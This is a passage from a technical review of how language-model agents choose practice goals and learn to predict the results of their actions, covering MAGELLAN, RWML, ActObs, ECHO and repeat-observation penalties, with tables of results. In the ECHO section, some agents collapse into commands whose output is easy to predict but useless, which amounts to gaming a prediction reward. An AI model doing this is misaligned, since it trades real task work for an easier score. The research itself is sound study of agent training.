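This is absolute learning progress, computed from predicted rather than measured success rates. At the start of training, the agent always picks goals uniformly at random. Later, it does so 20% of the time and otherwise picks each goal with a probability proportional to its absolute learning progress.

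The table works this out for three goals, with invented predictions.

| Goal | Old prediction | New prediction | Absolute progress | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mastered: grasp the rabbit, which is in the room | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 12% |
| Impossible: grow the deer, with no water in the room | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 9% |
| Improving: grow the carrot, with seed and water in the room | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.27 | 79% |

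The carrot accounts for 0.27 of the 0.30 total progress, or 90%. Its chance of selection is therefore $0.8 \times 0.9$ plus a third of the random 20%, or about 79%. If the prediction for the rabbit later fell from 0.97 to 0.70, that loss would count as much as the carrot's gain.

Small prediction errors add up over a large set of goals. Suppose 20,000 impossible goals each show a false progress of 0.001, while 30 useful goals each show a real progress of 0.3. The totals are 20 and 9, so the agent would choose impossible goals more than twice as often as useful ones. To avoid this, the predictions for impossible goals must stay almost constant.

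### Little-Zoo

Gaven and colleagues built a text game called Little-Zoo to test the method. A goal consists of an instruction and the four objects in the room. As in WorldLLM's game, seeds need water and baby herbivores need grown plants, but Little-Zoo also has baby carnivores, which need a grown herbivore. Growing a lion therefore takes at least ten commands, and the game allows fifteen.

These rules make many goals impossible. For example, an agent can't grow a coyote in a room with water, a baby coyote, a baby elephant and a baby cow, because there is no plant to feed the herbivores. Of the 25,000 goals in the main experiment, 80% were impossible, 16% were about grasping an object, 3.2% about growing a plant, 0.7% about growing a herbivore and 0.1% about growing a carnivore. The full game has about 20 million goals, 92% of them impossible. The researchers chose an easier mix because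 random exploration took too long to find useful goals in the full set.

The researchers trained Flan-T5, a model with 248 million parameters, eight times with each method of choosing goals, for 500,000 episodes per run. Among the methods that didn't use expert-made groups of goals, only MAGELLAN reached 90% success in all four achievable categories. The agent that chose goals uniformly at random spent most of its episodes on impossible ones. The agent that tracked its progress on each goal separately mostly returned to goals it had already practised, got stuck on one category at a time and never mastered the carnivore goals.

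Every method had the same number of episodes, though perhaps not the same number of commands. This makes the experiment a fairer test of curiosity than WorldLLM's, where the curious explorers took many more steps than the random one. In Little-Zoo, the choice of goals made the same number of episodes more useful.

An agent that tracked its progress on groups of goals made by experts learned faster than MAGELLAN. It explored by picking one of five groups at random, so a fifth of its random picks were for growing carnivores. MAGELLAN chose among individual goals and picked growing a carnivore about once in 800 random picks. The experts had also put all the impossible goals in a separate group. Gaven and colleagues acknowledge that the expert grouping would have failed if the impossible goals had been mixed in with the others.

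The language model's pretrained knowledge was not enough for good estimates. When the researchers froze the model and trained only the small network on top, the agent got no further than growing plants. Sharing one set of trainable weights between the policy and the predictor worked better, but the agent still didn't master carnivores. The successful version used separate LoRA weights for the policy and the predictor.

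### Unseen goals and replaced goals

Throughout training, the researchers also compared the predicted and actual success rates on goals the agent had never practised. The table gives the average errors.

| Goal | MAGELLAN | Per-goal tracking | Expert groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| Grow plant | 0.05 | 0.78 | 0.03 |
| Grow herbivore | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| Grow carnivore | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.28 |
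| Mean | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.09 |

Per-goal tracking has no information about a new goal, so it predicts zero success and its error equals the agent's success rate. Its zero error on carnivore goals therefore means that its agent never grew a carnivore. The comparison with expert groups is more informative, and MAGELLAN did almost as well as they did without being told which goals belong together. MAGELLAN and the expert groups both overestimated success at growing carnivores, because their agents did worse on unseen carnivore goals than on those they had practised.

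In another test, the researchers interrupted a MAGELLAN run every 50,000 episodes, replaced all its goals with unseen ones from the same categories, and continued training for 50,000 episodes with each method. When they replaced the goals while the agent was learning to grow carnivores, MAGELLAN identified the new carnivore goals as promising and kept up with the method that used expert groups. When they replaced the goals late in training, agents that switched to uniform choice or per-goal tracking lost some of their skill and didn't recover it within the 50,000 episodes.

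MAGELLAN had no such advantage after the first 50,000 episodes. The agent had mastered grasping and growing plants and was making no progress on anything else, so MAGELLAN had to rely on random picks. The agent found the next learnable goals sooner with the expert groups.

### Choosing tasks for larger models

Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel (2026), in *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models*, address this weakness. They point out that recent progress provides no information about a task the agent has never completed, and that it ignores how practice on one task helps with others. In their method, a language model estimates before training which tasks would help with which others, and which skills suggest that the agent is ready for a new task. Leaving out some scaling, a task's priority is

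$$|LP(m)|^{\rho}\,\big(w(m) + \alpha D(m)\big),$$

where $w(m)$ is the importance of task $m$ itself and $D(m)$ is its estimated benefit for tasks not yet solved. A tenth of practice goes to tasks with little success so far that the agent seems ready to learn.

They tested the method on 256 goals in the survival game Craftax, with an agent that was not itself a language model. When the only target was placing a furnace, the agent succeeded 79% of the time, while one guided by learning progress alone never did. For reaching the dungeon, the rates were 44% and 2%. But the plain version could not tell which other goals would help, so it practised them all equally until it made progress on the target.

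When all 256 goals counted equally, choosing goals by learning progress alone beat choosing them uniformly, and the language model's estimates mainly made learning a little faster. The estimates helped more when the agent could reuse its learned skills as subroutines, raising average success from 25.5% to 31.3%.

Yu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PAC*, used learning progress to train much larger language models, with up to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics, programming and logic puzzles. The training algorithm samples several answers to each question and compares their rewards. For each group of tasks $i$, the method multiplies two signals:

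$$u_i = (1 + s_i^{\text{prog}})\, s_i^{\text{adv}}.$$

The first, $s_i^{\text{prog}}$, is the recent trend in the group's average reward, relative to the trends in the other groups. A falling reward lowers a group's priority, whereas in MAGELLAN a falling success rate raises priority. The second, $s_i^{\text{adv}}$, is large when answers to the same question earn clearly different rewards, so the model can learn from comparing them.

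With Qwen2.5-7B, the method averaged 0.517 across the three subjects, compared with 0.435 for random choice and 0.487 for the best competing method. With the 32-billion-parameter model, the corresponding scores were 0.600, 0.556 and 0.589. Removing the progress signal hurt performance more than removing the other signal. Without it, training kept returning to logic puzzles after rewards on them had stopped rising. These results suggest that learning progress remains useful with larger models, but the models answered questions rather than acting in an environment. The method also used at most nine predefined groups of tasks, so it didn't have to estimate progress on thousands of separate goals, as MAGELLAN does.

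Other training schedules for language models use difficulty alone. The survey by Yang and colleagues lists one, DARS, that gives more computation to problems the model often gets wrong. In Little-Zoo, such a rule would favour the impossible goals, since the agent's success rate is low both on those and on goals it has yet to learn.

### Relying on skills and asking for help

An agent can also use estimates of its success to plan. In *HERAKLES* (Carta, Gaven and colleagues, 2025), a language model plans in the survival game Crafter by giving subgoals to a smaller network, and it may choose only subgoals that the network is likely to achieve. A planner therefore needs goals with a high estimated chance of success, whereas MAGELLAN selects practice goals for which that estimate is changing.

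Romac used similar estimates to let a small language model decide when to ask for help. For each question, the model can answer by itself or pass the question to one of several helpers. A predictor estimates the reward $R$ for each option's answer and its cost $C$, which is zero or negative, and the system usually picks the option with the highest

$$U = \beta R + (1-\beta)\, C.$$

Suppose a helper has an expected reward of 0.75 and a cost of −0.5, while the model's own answer has an expected reward of 0.45 and no cost. If $\beta$ is 0.8, the helper's utility is $0.6 - 0.1 = 0.5$ and the model's is 0.36, so the system asks for help. If $\beta$ is 0.4, the helper's utility falls to zero and the model's to 0.18, so the model answers itself.

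In the first experiment, the questions were additions and divisions, and the helpers were three calculators with different costs and levels of precision. After 2,048 questions, the system's choices were optimal or close to it. But Romac designed the problems so that calling a calculator was always better than letting the model answer. The experiment therefore tested whether the system could choose between calculators, not whether it could tell when the model needed one.

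The second experiment used MMLU-Pro, a set of exam-style questions on 14 subjects, with three other language models as helpers. The small model could sometimes save money by answering a question itself. With Llama 3.2 1B as the small model and $\beta$ at 0.8, the learned estimates earned a utility of 0.63. Using each option's average results in the question's subject earned 0.60, and using its overall average earned 0.53. With Qwen2.5 0.5B, the figures were 0.58, 0.60 and 0.53. The learned estimates were about as good as averages that required subject labels. The evaluation had only 64 questions, so a difference of 0.03 amounts to about two questions.

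This ability could help the model learn from the answers it receives, but its question-answering weights stayed fixed in these experiments. Romac therefore describes asking for help as a precursor to functional grounding.

### What the predictor learns about the world

Predicting success requires some information about the environment, because success depends on what is in the room. Gaven and colleagues plotted the predictor's internal representations of impossible goals and found that training had grouped many of them by the missing object, with one cluster for goals that were impossible without water, for example. Romac concludes that learning to estimate one's own competence is a form of grounding.

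The clusters suggest that the predictor learned which missing objects lead to failure, but it could learn this without being able to predict what happens when the agent pours water on a seed. Its estimates also depend on both the agent's skill and the game's rules, which stayed the same throughout training. When the agent had mastered only grasping, the predictor's representations of achievable herbivore and carnivore goals were mixed with those of impossible goals. In the version with shared weights, where the agent never mastered carnivores, the predictor still treated those goals as impossible at the end of training. A good world model would have distinguished impossible goals from those the agent had not yet learned to achieve.

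The predictor also doesn't need special access to the agent. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey, defines metacognition as the ability to monitor, assess and regulate one's own cognitive processes, but MAGELLAN's predictor learns only from goals and outcomes, which another model could learn from just as well. In one test, it accurately tracked a simulated student who learned algebra, then geometry, then number theory, even though there was no real learner whose internal state it could have used.

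The Little-Zoo experiments therefore show which goals an agent can reach and how well a model can estimate this. None of them tested whether the agent or the predictor could predict the result of a particular action. The version that mastered every category also kept the predictor's trained weights separate from the policy's, so what the predictor learned about missing water could affect the agent only by changing which goals it practised.

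## Training language models to predict the results of their actions

In WorldLLM and MAGELLAN, the model that chose the actions never learned to predict their results. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 train the acting model itself to predict these results. They need no extra labels, because each recorded action is already paired with the text that the environment returned, which is what the model learns to predict.

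### Scoring a prediction by its meaning

*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (RWML) adds a training stage before the usual training with rewards for completed tasks. The untrained model attempts each training task several times, and a program splits the records of these attempts into transitions. The model then receives the history and one recorded action, and writes out its reasoning and a prediction of the next observation.

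In one ALFWorld example, the action was to walk to a countertop. The trained model predicted a knife, a spoon, a bowl, a bottle and a fork. The game's real answer listed butter knives, forks, a spoon and wine bottles, along with a mug, a spatula and some sponges. Next-word training would penalise this prediction for every difference in wording and numbering. RWML compares meanings instead. It passes both texts through an embedding model $E$, a separate network that turns texts with similar meanings into similar vectors, and measures the distance

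$$d(\hat{s}_{t+1}, s_{t+1}) = 1 - \cos\big(E(\hat{s}_{t+1}),\, E(s_{t+1})\big),$$

where $\hat{s}_{t+1}$ is the prediction and $s_{t+1}$ the real observation. In ALFWorld the reward is 1 if the distance is below 0.2, and 0 otherwise.

The training algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a relative of PPO that needs no value head. It samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each reward with the group's average:

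$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}.$$

If two of eight predictions are close enough, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Those two predictions get an advantage of 1.73 and become more probable, while the other six get −0.58. If all eight are close enough, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that transition.

RWML therefore removes most of the easy transitions before training. A copy of the model, trained on a tenth of the data, predicts each remaining transition ten times. If any prediction comes very close to the real observation, the transition has only a one in ten chance of staying in the training set. Much like a curiosity reward, this filter selects by prediction error, but it acts on experience the agent has already collected, so it doesn't affect where the agent goes.

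The filter was essential for the weaker model, Qwen2.5-7B. So many of its actions in ALFWorld were invalid that, without the filter, it mostly practised predicting the results of failed commands. Its success rate fell to 2.9%, below the untrained model's 13.0%. Leaving out the filter did little harm with scripted records that contained no invalid actions.

ALFWorld success also depended on how predictions were scored. It was 32.6% after training with the embedding model as judge, but 14.5% when a much larger language model did the scoring. The larger model gave the maximum score to a prediction that the next observation would "describe the contents of countertop 1", which is true of any visit to the countertop, whatever is on it. Embedding similarity barely changes when a field is missing from structured data, so RWML uses word overlap to score predictions of software tool output.

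### What prediction training added to task training

The second stage is ordinary reinforcement learning with a reward for finishing the task. The experiments used Qwen2.5-7B in ALFWorld and Qwen3-8B in τ²-Bench. In τ²-Bench, the agent handles customer service for a shop, an airline or a phone company. It calls software tools and talks to a customer played by another language model, so it has to predict both the tools' output and the customer's replies. The table gives average success rates in percent.

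| Training | ALFWorld | τ²-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0 | 31.9 |
| Reward for correct format only | 15.1 | 32.2 |
| Next-word training on the results | 2.8 | 27.9 |
| RWML | 32.6 | 38.8 |
| Task reward | 81.0 | 38.0 |
| Next-word training, then task reward | 80.4 | 40.3 |
| RWML, then task reward | 87.9 | 43.7 |
| Imitation of expert records | 82.5 | 43.7 |

Adding RWML before task training raised scores by 6.9 points in ALFWorld and 5.7 in τ²-Bench. RWML alone, which gives no reward for solving tasks, matched task training in τ²-Bench but fell far short of it in ALFWorld.

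The model in the second row saw the same transitions as the model trained with RWML alone, for the same amount of training, but was rewarded only for well-formed answers. It hardly improved, so exposure to the transitions and practice with the answer format do not explain the gains of RWML alone. The comparison using both stages has no such control, and the RWML agent there had more training in total than the agent with task reward alone. However, the next-word version also had an extra stage on the same transitions and gained nothing in ALFWorld, so extra training is less likely to explain the 6.9 points.

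A second evaluation on τ²-Bench used GPT-4.1 to play the customer and allowed 100 steps instead of 30. RWML alone scored 45.3 and RWML with task training scored 46.0, while task training alone stayed at 38.0. Under these conditions, nearly all of the benefit came from learning to predict.

After RWML, the models also took fewer invalid or unhelpful actions. In ALFWorld, these fell from 59% to 39% of all actions, and in τ²-Bench, invalid tool calls fell from 25% to 9%.

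RWML also caused less forgetting than next-word training on the same transitions. After training in ALFWorld, the next-word model lost 10.1 points on MMLU-Redux, a test of general knowledge, while the RWML model lost 2.4. On competition mathematics, the next-word model lost 3.8 points and the RWML model lost none. The RWML model's largest loss was 4.0 points on graduate-level science questions, where the next-word model lost 7.6. Qwen3-8B lost at most 1.1 points on any test after RWML training on τ²-Bench. These results agree with *RL's Razor*, and RWML also changed fewer of the model's weights than next-word training did. The measurements come from the prediction stage, before any task training.

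### Learning from the actions an expert did not take

The method in *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) needs expert demonstrations but no rewards. At each step of a demonstration, the agent also tries several other actions and records the result of each.

Two methods turn the extra transitions into training data. In implicit world modelling, the model first learns, through next-word training, to predict the observation after each action, and then learns to imitate the expert. In self-reflection, the model sees the results of the expert's action and of the alternatives, and writes an explanation of why the expert's choice was better. It then trains on the explanation followed by the expert's action. In an online shop, for example, the explanation might be that a red shirt exceeds the customer's budget.

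They tested both methods on eight benchmarks with three models, and both beat plain imitation in every combination, by 0.6 to 18.4 points. The table shows success rates for Llama-3.1-8B on six of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Imitation | Prediction, then imitation | Self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 80.5 | 85.9 | 85.2 |
| ScienceWorld (school science) | 54.7 | 57.0 | 68.0 |
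| TravelPlanner (itineraries) | 17.2 | 25.0 | 32.2 |
| Tau-Bench (customer service) | 35.9 | 40.8 | 41.7 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 47.3 | 58.6 | 58.2 |
| WebArena-Lite (websites) | 4.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

Learning to predict helped most in WebShop, whose pages respond predictably. Self-reflection did better where the agent had to respect several constraints at once, as in planning a trip. In ALFWorld tasks that differed from the training tasks, prediction raised Llama's success rate from 63.3% to 78.1%. Both methods still led imitation after the same reinforcement learning with GRPO, scoring 97.7% (prediction) and 98.5% (self-reflection) on ALFWorld, compared with 93.8% for imitation.

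The prediction version had the same number of weight updates as plain imitation, so it had less practice at copying the expert. Zhang, Chen and colleagues also trained a model to prefer the expert's actions to the same alternatives without showing it what the alternatives led to, which helps to isolate the value of seeing results. This model reached 53.1% in WebShop and 82.8% in ALFWorld, lower than both methods that used the results, though its training was unstable.

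The gains were smaller when the RWML researchers reproduced these methods with Qwen2.5-7B in ALFWorld. Imitation scored 82.5%, prediction followed by imitation 83.1% and self-reflection 83.3%. The original results for that model on the familiar tasks were 78.1%, 82.8% and 82.0%. Much of the difference comes from a stronger imitation baseline, which suggests that learning from alternative actions partly makes up for imperfect imitation training.

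Next-word prediction helped here, but in the RWML experiments it ruined the agent's performance when used alone. One likely reason is that imitation training followed it here and taught the agent to produce actions again.

### Leaving the environment's text in the loss

A recorded episode contains both actions and their results, so a model could learn to predict the results without any new interaction. Agent training normally prevents this by masking the environment's text out of the loss, though the model still reads that text as context. The masking seems sensible because an agent has to write commands but never the computer's output.

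Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mask the Environment*, removed the mask. With $\mathcal{A}$ for the positions of action tokens and $\mathcal{O}$ for those of observation tokens, their method, ActObs, minimises

$$L_\lambda = -\frac{\sum_{i \in \mathcal{A}} \log p(y_i \mid y_{<i}) + \lambda \sum_{i \in \mathcal{O}} \log p(y_i \mid y_{<i})}{|\mathcal{A}| + \lambda |\mathcal{O}|}.$$

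Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives ordinary behavioural cloning. ActObs uses $\lambda = 1$, which weights both kinds of token equally. The model processes the same text either way, so the change adds almost no computation.

The training data were 50,000 episodes in which DeepSeek-V3.2, a larger model, typed commands into a computer terminal and read the output. About 45% of the tokens were observations. After cloning, every model received the same GRPO training, with a reward for solved tasks. The test was Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 terminal tasks, and each model attempted every task 16 times. Pass@1 is the average success rate of a single attempt, and pass@16 is the share of tasks that the agent solved at least once in 16 attempts.

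| Model | Loss during cloning | Pass@1 after cloning | Pass@16 after cloning | Pass@1 after GRPO | Pass@16 after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Actions only | 4.5 | 16.9 | 5.6 | 18.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | Actions and observations | 4.4 | 18.0 | 7.2 | 19.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | Actions only | 9.2 | 24.7 | 12.3 | 23.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | Actions and observations | 7.9 | 22.5 | 11.0 | 27.0 |

Including the observations did not improve scores after cloning and sometimes lowered them slightly. The benefit appeared only after reinforcement learning, when the smaller model did better at every number of attempts and the larger one did worse with a single attempt but better with many. The larger model's action-only version had become more reliable on tasks it could already solve, but the share of tasks it solved in at least one attempt had fallen from 24.7% to 23.6%.

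The 3.4-point gap at pass@16 is only three tasks, 24 against 21. The published error margins cover variation between attempts by one trained model but not between training runs, so the result for the larger model needs repeating. A separate test of code editing in six programming languages supports the general pattern. On that test, the smaller model's pass@1 after GRPO was 13.9 with observations in the loss and 9.7 without, although the version trained with observations had started slightly behind.

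### A wider range of attempts

Reinforcement learning tends to concentrate probability on what has already worked. In *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) call an extreme form of this "exploration collapse". Training on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's success rate per attempt from 16.3% to 25.6%, but lowered the share of puzzles it solved at least once in eight attempts from 47.3% to 34.0%. Both measures rose in ALFWorld and WebShop, whose descriptions are more like the model's training text.

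ActObs reduced this narrowing. After GRPO, the larger ActObs model's choices had an average entropy of 0.78, against 0.72 for the action-only model, and it stayed closer to its starting policy. The two models had similar entropy on the first words of a command, and the extra variety came later, in the settings, file names and paths.

In one task, the agent had to start a virtual machine that needed more than the default amount of memory. The ActObs agent tried 128 and 512 megabytes before succeeding with 1,024. The action-only agent failed all 16 attempts. Making its choices more random, until its entropy matched the ActObs agent's, changed none of its scores by more than 0.7 points and solved no new task, so the ActObs agent's advantage depends on where its choices vary.

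The agent explores more widely because reinforcement learning starts from a different policy. Unlike a bonus for new states, this training does not reward the agent for trying something new.

Zhang, Makhija and colleagues attribute the benefit of training on real observations to the model's knowledge of consequences, but their controls only partly support this. Pairing each action with an observation from another episode cut pass@1 after cloning from 7.9 to 3.7, so training on false consequences does harm. But replacing the observations with unrelated computer logs left pass@1 at 7.9. The benefit of real observations appears only after GRPO, and they report no GRPO results for either control. Training on observations first and actions second, with the same amount of each, gave the larger model a pass@16 of 23.6 after GRPO, no better than training on actions alone. A similar order helped in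 *Early Experience*, but the transitions there came from actions the expert had not taken.

### Accuracy and surprise pull in opposite directions

These methods train a model to minimize $-\log p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$. A curiosity reward based on prediction error gives the agent more reward when this quantity is large. The two can work together, as in Schmidhuber's 1991 design, where the world model and the agent have separate objectives. They conflict only when the reward for accuracy also determines which actions the agent takes.

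Suppose an agent has already read what is on a desk. Beside the desk is a closed drawer containing one of five equally likely objects. The agent can look at the desk again or open the drawer.

| Action | Probability given to the real result | Reward for accuracy, $\log p$ | Reward for surprise, $-\log p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look at the desk again | 0.95 | −0.05 | 0.05 |
| Open the drawer | 0.20 | −1.61 | 1.61 |

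An agent that chose its actions to earn the accuracy reward would keep looking at the desk and never finish a task that required the object in the drawer. An agent rewarded for surprise would open the drawer, but it would face the noisy-TV problem if the contents changed at random after every visit.

RWML avoids the desk problem by training prediction and action separately. During prediction training, the action is already in the prompt, so the model can increase its reward only by predicting better. When it later chooses actions, it is rewarded for finishing tasks. *Early Experience* fixes the expert's path and the sampled alternatives before training begins. *Don't Mask the Environment* takes its actions from DeepSeek-V3.2's records and uses no prediction loss in the GRPO stage. Dull actions in the training data can still cause problems, as they did when RWML trained without its filter.

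The separation is weaker in ECHO, which trains prediction and action together. Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, add the prediction loss to GRPO while the agent is working in a terminal:

$$L = L_{\text{GRPO}} + \lambda L_{\text{Env}}.$$

With $\lambda$ at 0.05, ECHO raised Qwen3-14B's pass@1 on Terminal-Bench 2.0 to 10.8%, from 5.2% with GRPO alone. At 0.1, the agent stopped improving or got worse. At 0.2, some runs collapsed into commands whose output was easy to predict but no longer useful, a real case of the desk problem. The loss doesn't directly reward commands for having predictable output, so the collapse probably came through the weights that prediction and action share. ECHO avoids the collapse by keeping $\lambda$ small.

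A system called VAGEN rewards the acting agent for correct descriptions and predictions during task training. Chen, Zhu and colleagues compared their own version of it with SPA, a method that trains prediction first and then switches to task reward. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, SPA solved 59.8% of Sokoban puzzles and the VAGEN version solved 44.5%. An agent given written coordinates for the objects, but no prediction training, solved 52.7%. In FrozenLake, a game about crossing a grid without falling into holes, SPA succeeded 70.9% of the time, the VAGEN version 37.7% and the agent with coordinates alone 27.6%. Chen, Zhu and colleagues suggest that the prediction reward interferes with the task reward, but they did not test whether agents earned the prediction reward by choosing predictable moves.

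*What You Think is What You See* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) uses the opposite sign, giving the agent larger rewards for larger prediction errors. The agent, GLANCE, is a vision-language model with three billion parameters that writes down what it expects to see next. A small network converts this text into predicted image features. Training reduces the distance between these and the features of the real image, while the agent earns a reward proportional to that distance. Compared with VAGEN under a reward for task success, GLANCE raised Sokoban success from 0.61 to 0.74 and the average over five kinds of task from 0.76 to 0.80. The small network learned so fast that the reward soon faded, so the network was reset whenever its error stopped changing. After a reset, the reward partly reflects what the network has to relearn, as well as what the agent has yet to learn about its world.

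### Fewer prediction errors, and which experience reduces them

Prediction training reduces errors. After RWML, the model predicted 76.2% of 512 unseen transitions closely enough in ALFWorld, up from 16.8%, and 73.8% in τ²-Bench, up from 18.9%. Because these figures use the same measure as the training reward, two people also judged 100 predictions per model in each environment, without knowing which model had written them. They accepted a prediction only if it contained everything needed for the next decision. By that standard, accuracy rose from 11% to 67% in ALFWorld and from 13% to 61% in τ²-Bench.

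Shrivastava and colleagues tested how training on tasks affects prediction, a question the GLAM experiments had left open. They measured how well each model predicted terminal output in episodes recorded from a stronger model, so an agent could not score well by choosing easy commands. Training with GRPO alone helped models solve more tasks but barely changed their prediction error. With ECHO, Qwen3-8B's error per token fell from 0.29 to 0.07 on tasks like those in training, so the typical probability it gave to the correct token rose from 0.75 to 0.93. On two less familiar sets of tasks, the error fell from 0.46 to 0.32 and from 0.35 to 0.25.

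Cloning can even make prediction worse. In *Don't Mask the Environment*, the action-only models predicted terminal output less well after agent training than before it, while the ActObs models predicted it better. Part of the ActObs models' improvement came from a fixed phrase at the start of every output, but they also got better at predicting error messages and other text that varies.

Better prediction does not guarantee more success at tasks. Shrivastava and colleagues took a trained ECHO agent, removed the task reward and trained it further only on predicting the results of its commands. Its success rate rose by 10.0 points on a set of Python tasks, whose error messages often point to what needs fixing, but fell by 3.9 points on tasks where the output revealed less about which command to try next. In ALFWorld, RWML predicted results with 67% accuracy, as judged by humans, but succeeded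 at only 32.6% of tasks.

None of these studies tests whether curiosity would collect better transitions to learn from. RWML trains on the model's own attempts at tasks, *Early Experience* trains on randomly drawn alternative actions in ALFWorld, and ActObs trains on another model's records. The RWML paper acknowledges that the model's own attempts may miss rare states and unusual failures, and proposes more targeted collection as future work. Chen, Zhu and colleagues found that SPA's gains depended on gathering experience with a strong enough policy and covering a wide enough range of transitions, but they do not describe a curiosity-driven policy.

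In *GameBoyWorlds* (2026), one agent pressed buttons at random for 10,000 steps from each starting point in the training games, and another earned rewards for unfamiliar screens over two rounds of 100,000 steps. The world model trained on both sets of data together, so its accuracy can't show which agent's experience was more useful. GLANCE was tested with and without its curiosity reward, but the tests measured task success rather than prediction accuracy. *Curiosity-Critic* compares curiosity signals by prediction accuracy, but without a language model. That leaves WorldLLM as the only direct comparison of a language model's predictions, though it used unequal numbers of steps.

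## Rewards for new observations in multi-step agent training

Training can also add a curiosity signal directly to the reward that a language agent receives while it practises tasks. The agent then gets feedback on the many steps where the task itself gives no reward.

Agents trained on a task reward alone waste many of their steps. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (Dupty, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes two typical failures in ALFWorld in which the agent sees nothing new. In one, the agent repeats the same invalid command until it runs out of steps. In the other, it walks back and forth between the fridge and the microwave.

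### Charging for repeated observations

Dupty and colleagues' remedy is a small penalty. During each episode, a program keeps a list $M_t$ of every distinct observation so far. After each action it checks whether the environment's reply matches an entry exactly:

$$r_t^{\text{int}} = \begin{cases} -\gamma & \text{if } o_{t+1} \in M_t,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases} \qquad r_t = r_t^{\text{task}} + \lambda\, r_t^{\text{int}}.$$

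Here $\gamma$ is the size of the penalty, not a discount factor, and Dupty and colleagues set it to 1/40 of the reward for completing the task.

Failed commands need no special rule because ALFWorld returns the same message, "Nothing happens," for every impossible command. The first such message in an episode is new, so it carries no penalty. Each later one carries a penalty of $\gamma$, even if a different command failed.

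In one published game, the agent had to cool a mug and put it in the coffee machine. The table shows what an agent trained without the penalty did and the penalty it would have received with a success reward of 1 and $\lambda = 1$. The last two steps are slightly simplified.

| Step | Command | Reply | Seen before? | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Go to the sink | The sink is empty | No | 0 |
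| 2 | Go to the countertop | A mug is there | No | 0 |
| 3 | Take the mug | The agent picks it up | No | 0 |
| 4 | Go to the sink | The sink is empty | Yes | 0.025 |
| 5 | Go to the sink | Nothing happens | No | 0 |
| 6 | Go to the sink | Nothing happens | Yes | 0.025 |

This agent got "Nothing happens" on 31 of its 50 steps and never cooled the mug. With the penalty, thirty of those replies would have reduced its reward by 0.75 in total, three quarters of the reward for success. An agent trained with the penalty took the mug to the fridge and finished in eight steps.

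A bonus for new observations would look equivalent, but it gives a different incentive. If an episode contains $L$ observations, of which $n$ are distinct, the penalties add up to

$$-\gamma(L-n) = \gamma n - \gamma L.$$

The first term equals the reward from a bonus of $\gamma$ per new observation, and the second is a fixed deduction for every observation. With the bonus alone, the agent could increase its reward by visiting new places and delaying the task. With the penalty, visiting a new place adds no net reward. The formula also suggests a control that Dupty and colleagues did not run, a fixed deduction for every step, which might have shortened episodes by itself.

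A step that repeats an observation can still be useful. The agent may have to walk back to a closed fridge, which the game will describe in the same words as before. A small $\gamma$ keeps the penalty for such trips low. The list starts empty in every episode, so the penalty doesn't depend on whether the agent could have predicted what it saw. This makes the penalty closer to counting visits than to prediction error or learning progress.

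### What the penalty changed

Dupty and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with PPO for 300 updates. The trained model succeeded on 94.0% of ALFWorld tasks and 78.3% of WebShop tasks. ProxMO, the best of the other methods they compared, reached 90.6% and 67.1%, and plain PPO reached 54.4% and 51.5%. They took the other methods' figures from earlier papers, so differences in training could explain part of the gap.

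A second experiment better isolates the effect of the penalty. Two PPO agents trained for 100 updates with the same settings, random seed and sequence of games, but only one was penalized for repeats. The table gives percentages for ALFWorld.

| Measure | Familiar rooms, no penalty | Familiar rooms, penalty | New rooms, no penalty | New rooms, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 39.1 | 57.8 | 34.4 | 52.3 |
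| Steps with a repeated observation | 59.3 | 37.0 | 61.8 | 36.6 |
| Episodes in which the agent found the target object | 76.6 | 87.5 | 64.8 | 85.9 |
| Valid commands | 68.0 | 82.4 | 67.8 | 81.9 |

The penalised agent explored more widely than the other agent before it began to solve more tasks. By update 50, it had seen about 65,700 distinct game-observation pairs, compared with 50,400 for the other agent, but both solved about 21% of their training tasks. By update 100, the penalised agent solved 49% and the other agent 42%. This order is consistent with wider exploration leading to the later success, but each setting was run only once.

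Because the agent issues fewer invalid commands, Dupty and colleagues also conclude that it understands the environment's dynamics better. That evidence is weak because the prompt lists the valid commands at every step, so an agent can avoid invalid ones by choosing from the list without knowing what the commands do.

The advantage in valid commands also disappeared with longer training. In familiar rooms, 97.4% of the fully trained penalised agent's commands were valid, compared with 98.0% for an agent that Dupty and colleagues trained with GiGPO, a rival method without the penalty. The penalised agent still completed more tasks in familiar rooms, 95.3% against 89.1%, and its lead widened in new rooms, where it completed 94.5% against 82.8%. The agents differed in how they reacted to failure. In familiar rooms, about half of the GiGPO agent's invalid commands repeated one that had already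 failed in the same episode, compared with a quarter of the penalised agent's. In new rooms the shares were much closer, at 43% and 38%.

The size of the effect on repetition is uncertain. In one comparison in the paper, the GiGPO agent repeated itself on 45% of steps and the penalised agent on 12%. In another, which used a narrower definition of repetition, the figures were 17% and 9%. The change in definition can't fully explain the gap between the two comparisons, because the GiGPO agent's average episode was also about twice as long in the first as in the second. The paper didn't test whether either agent could predict the result of a command.

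### New, or informative?

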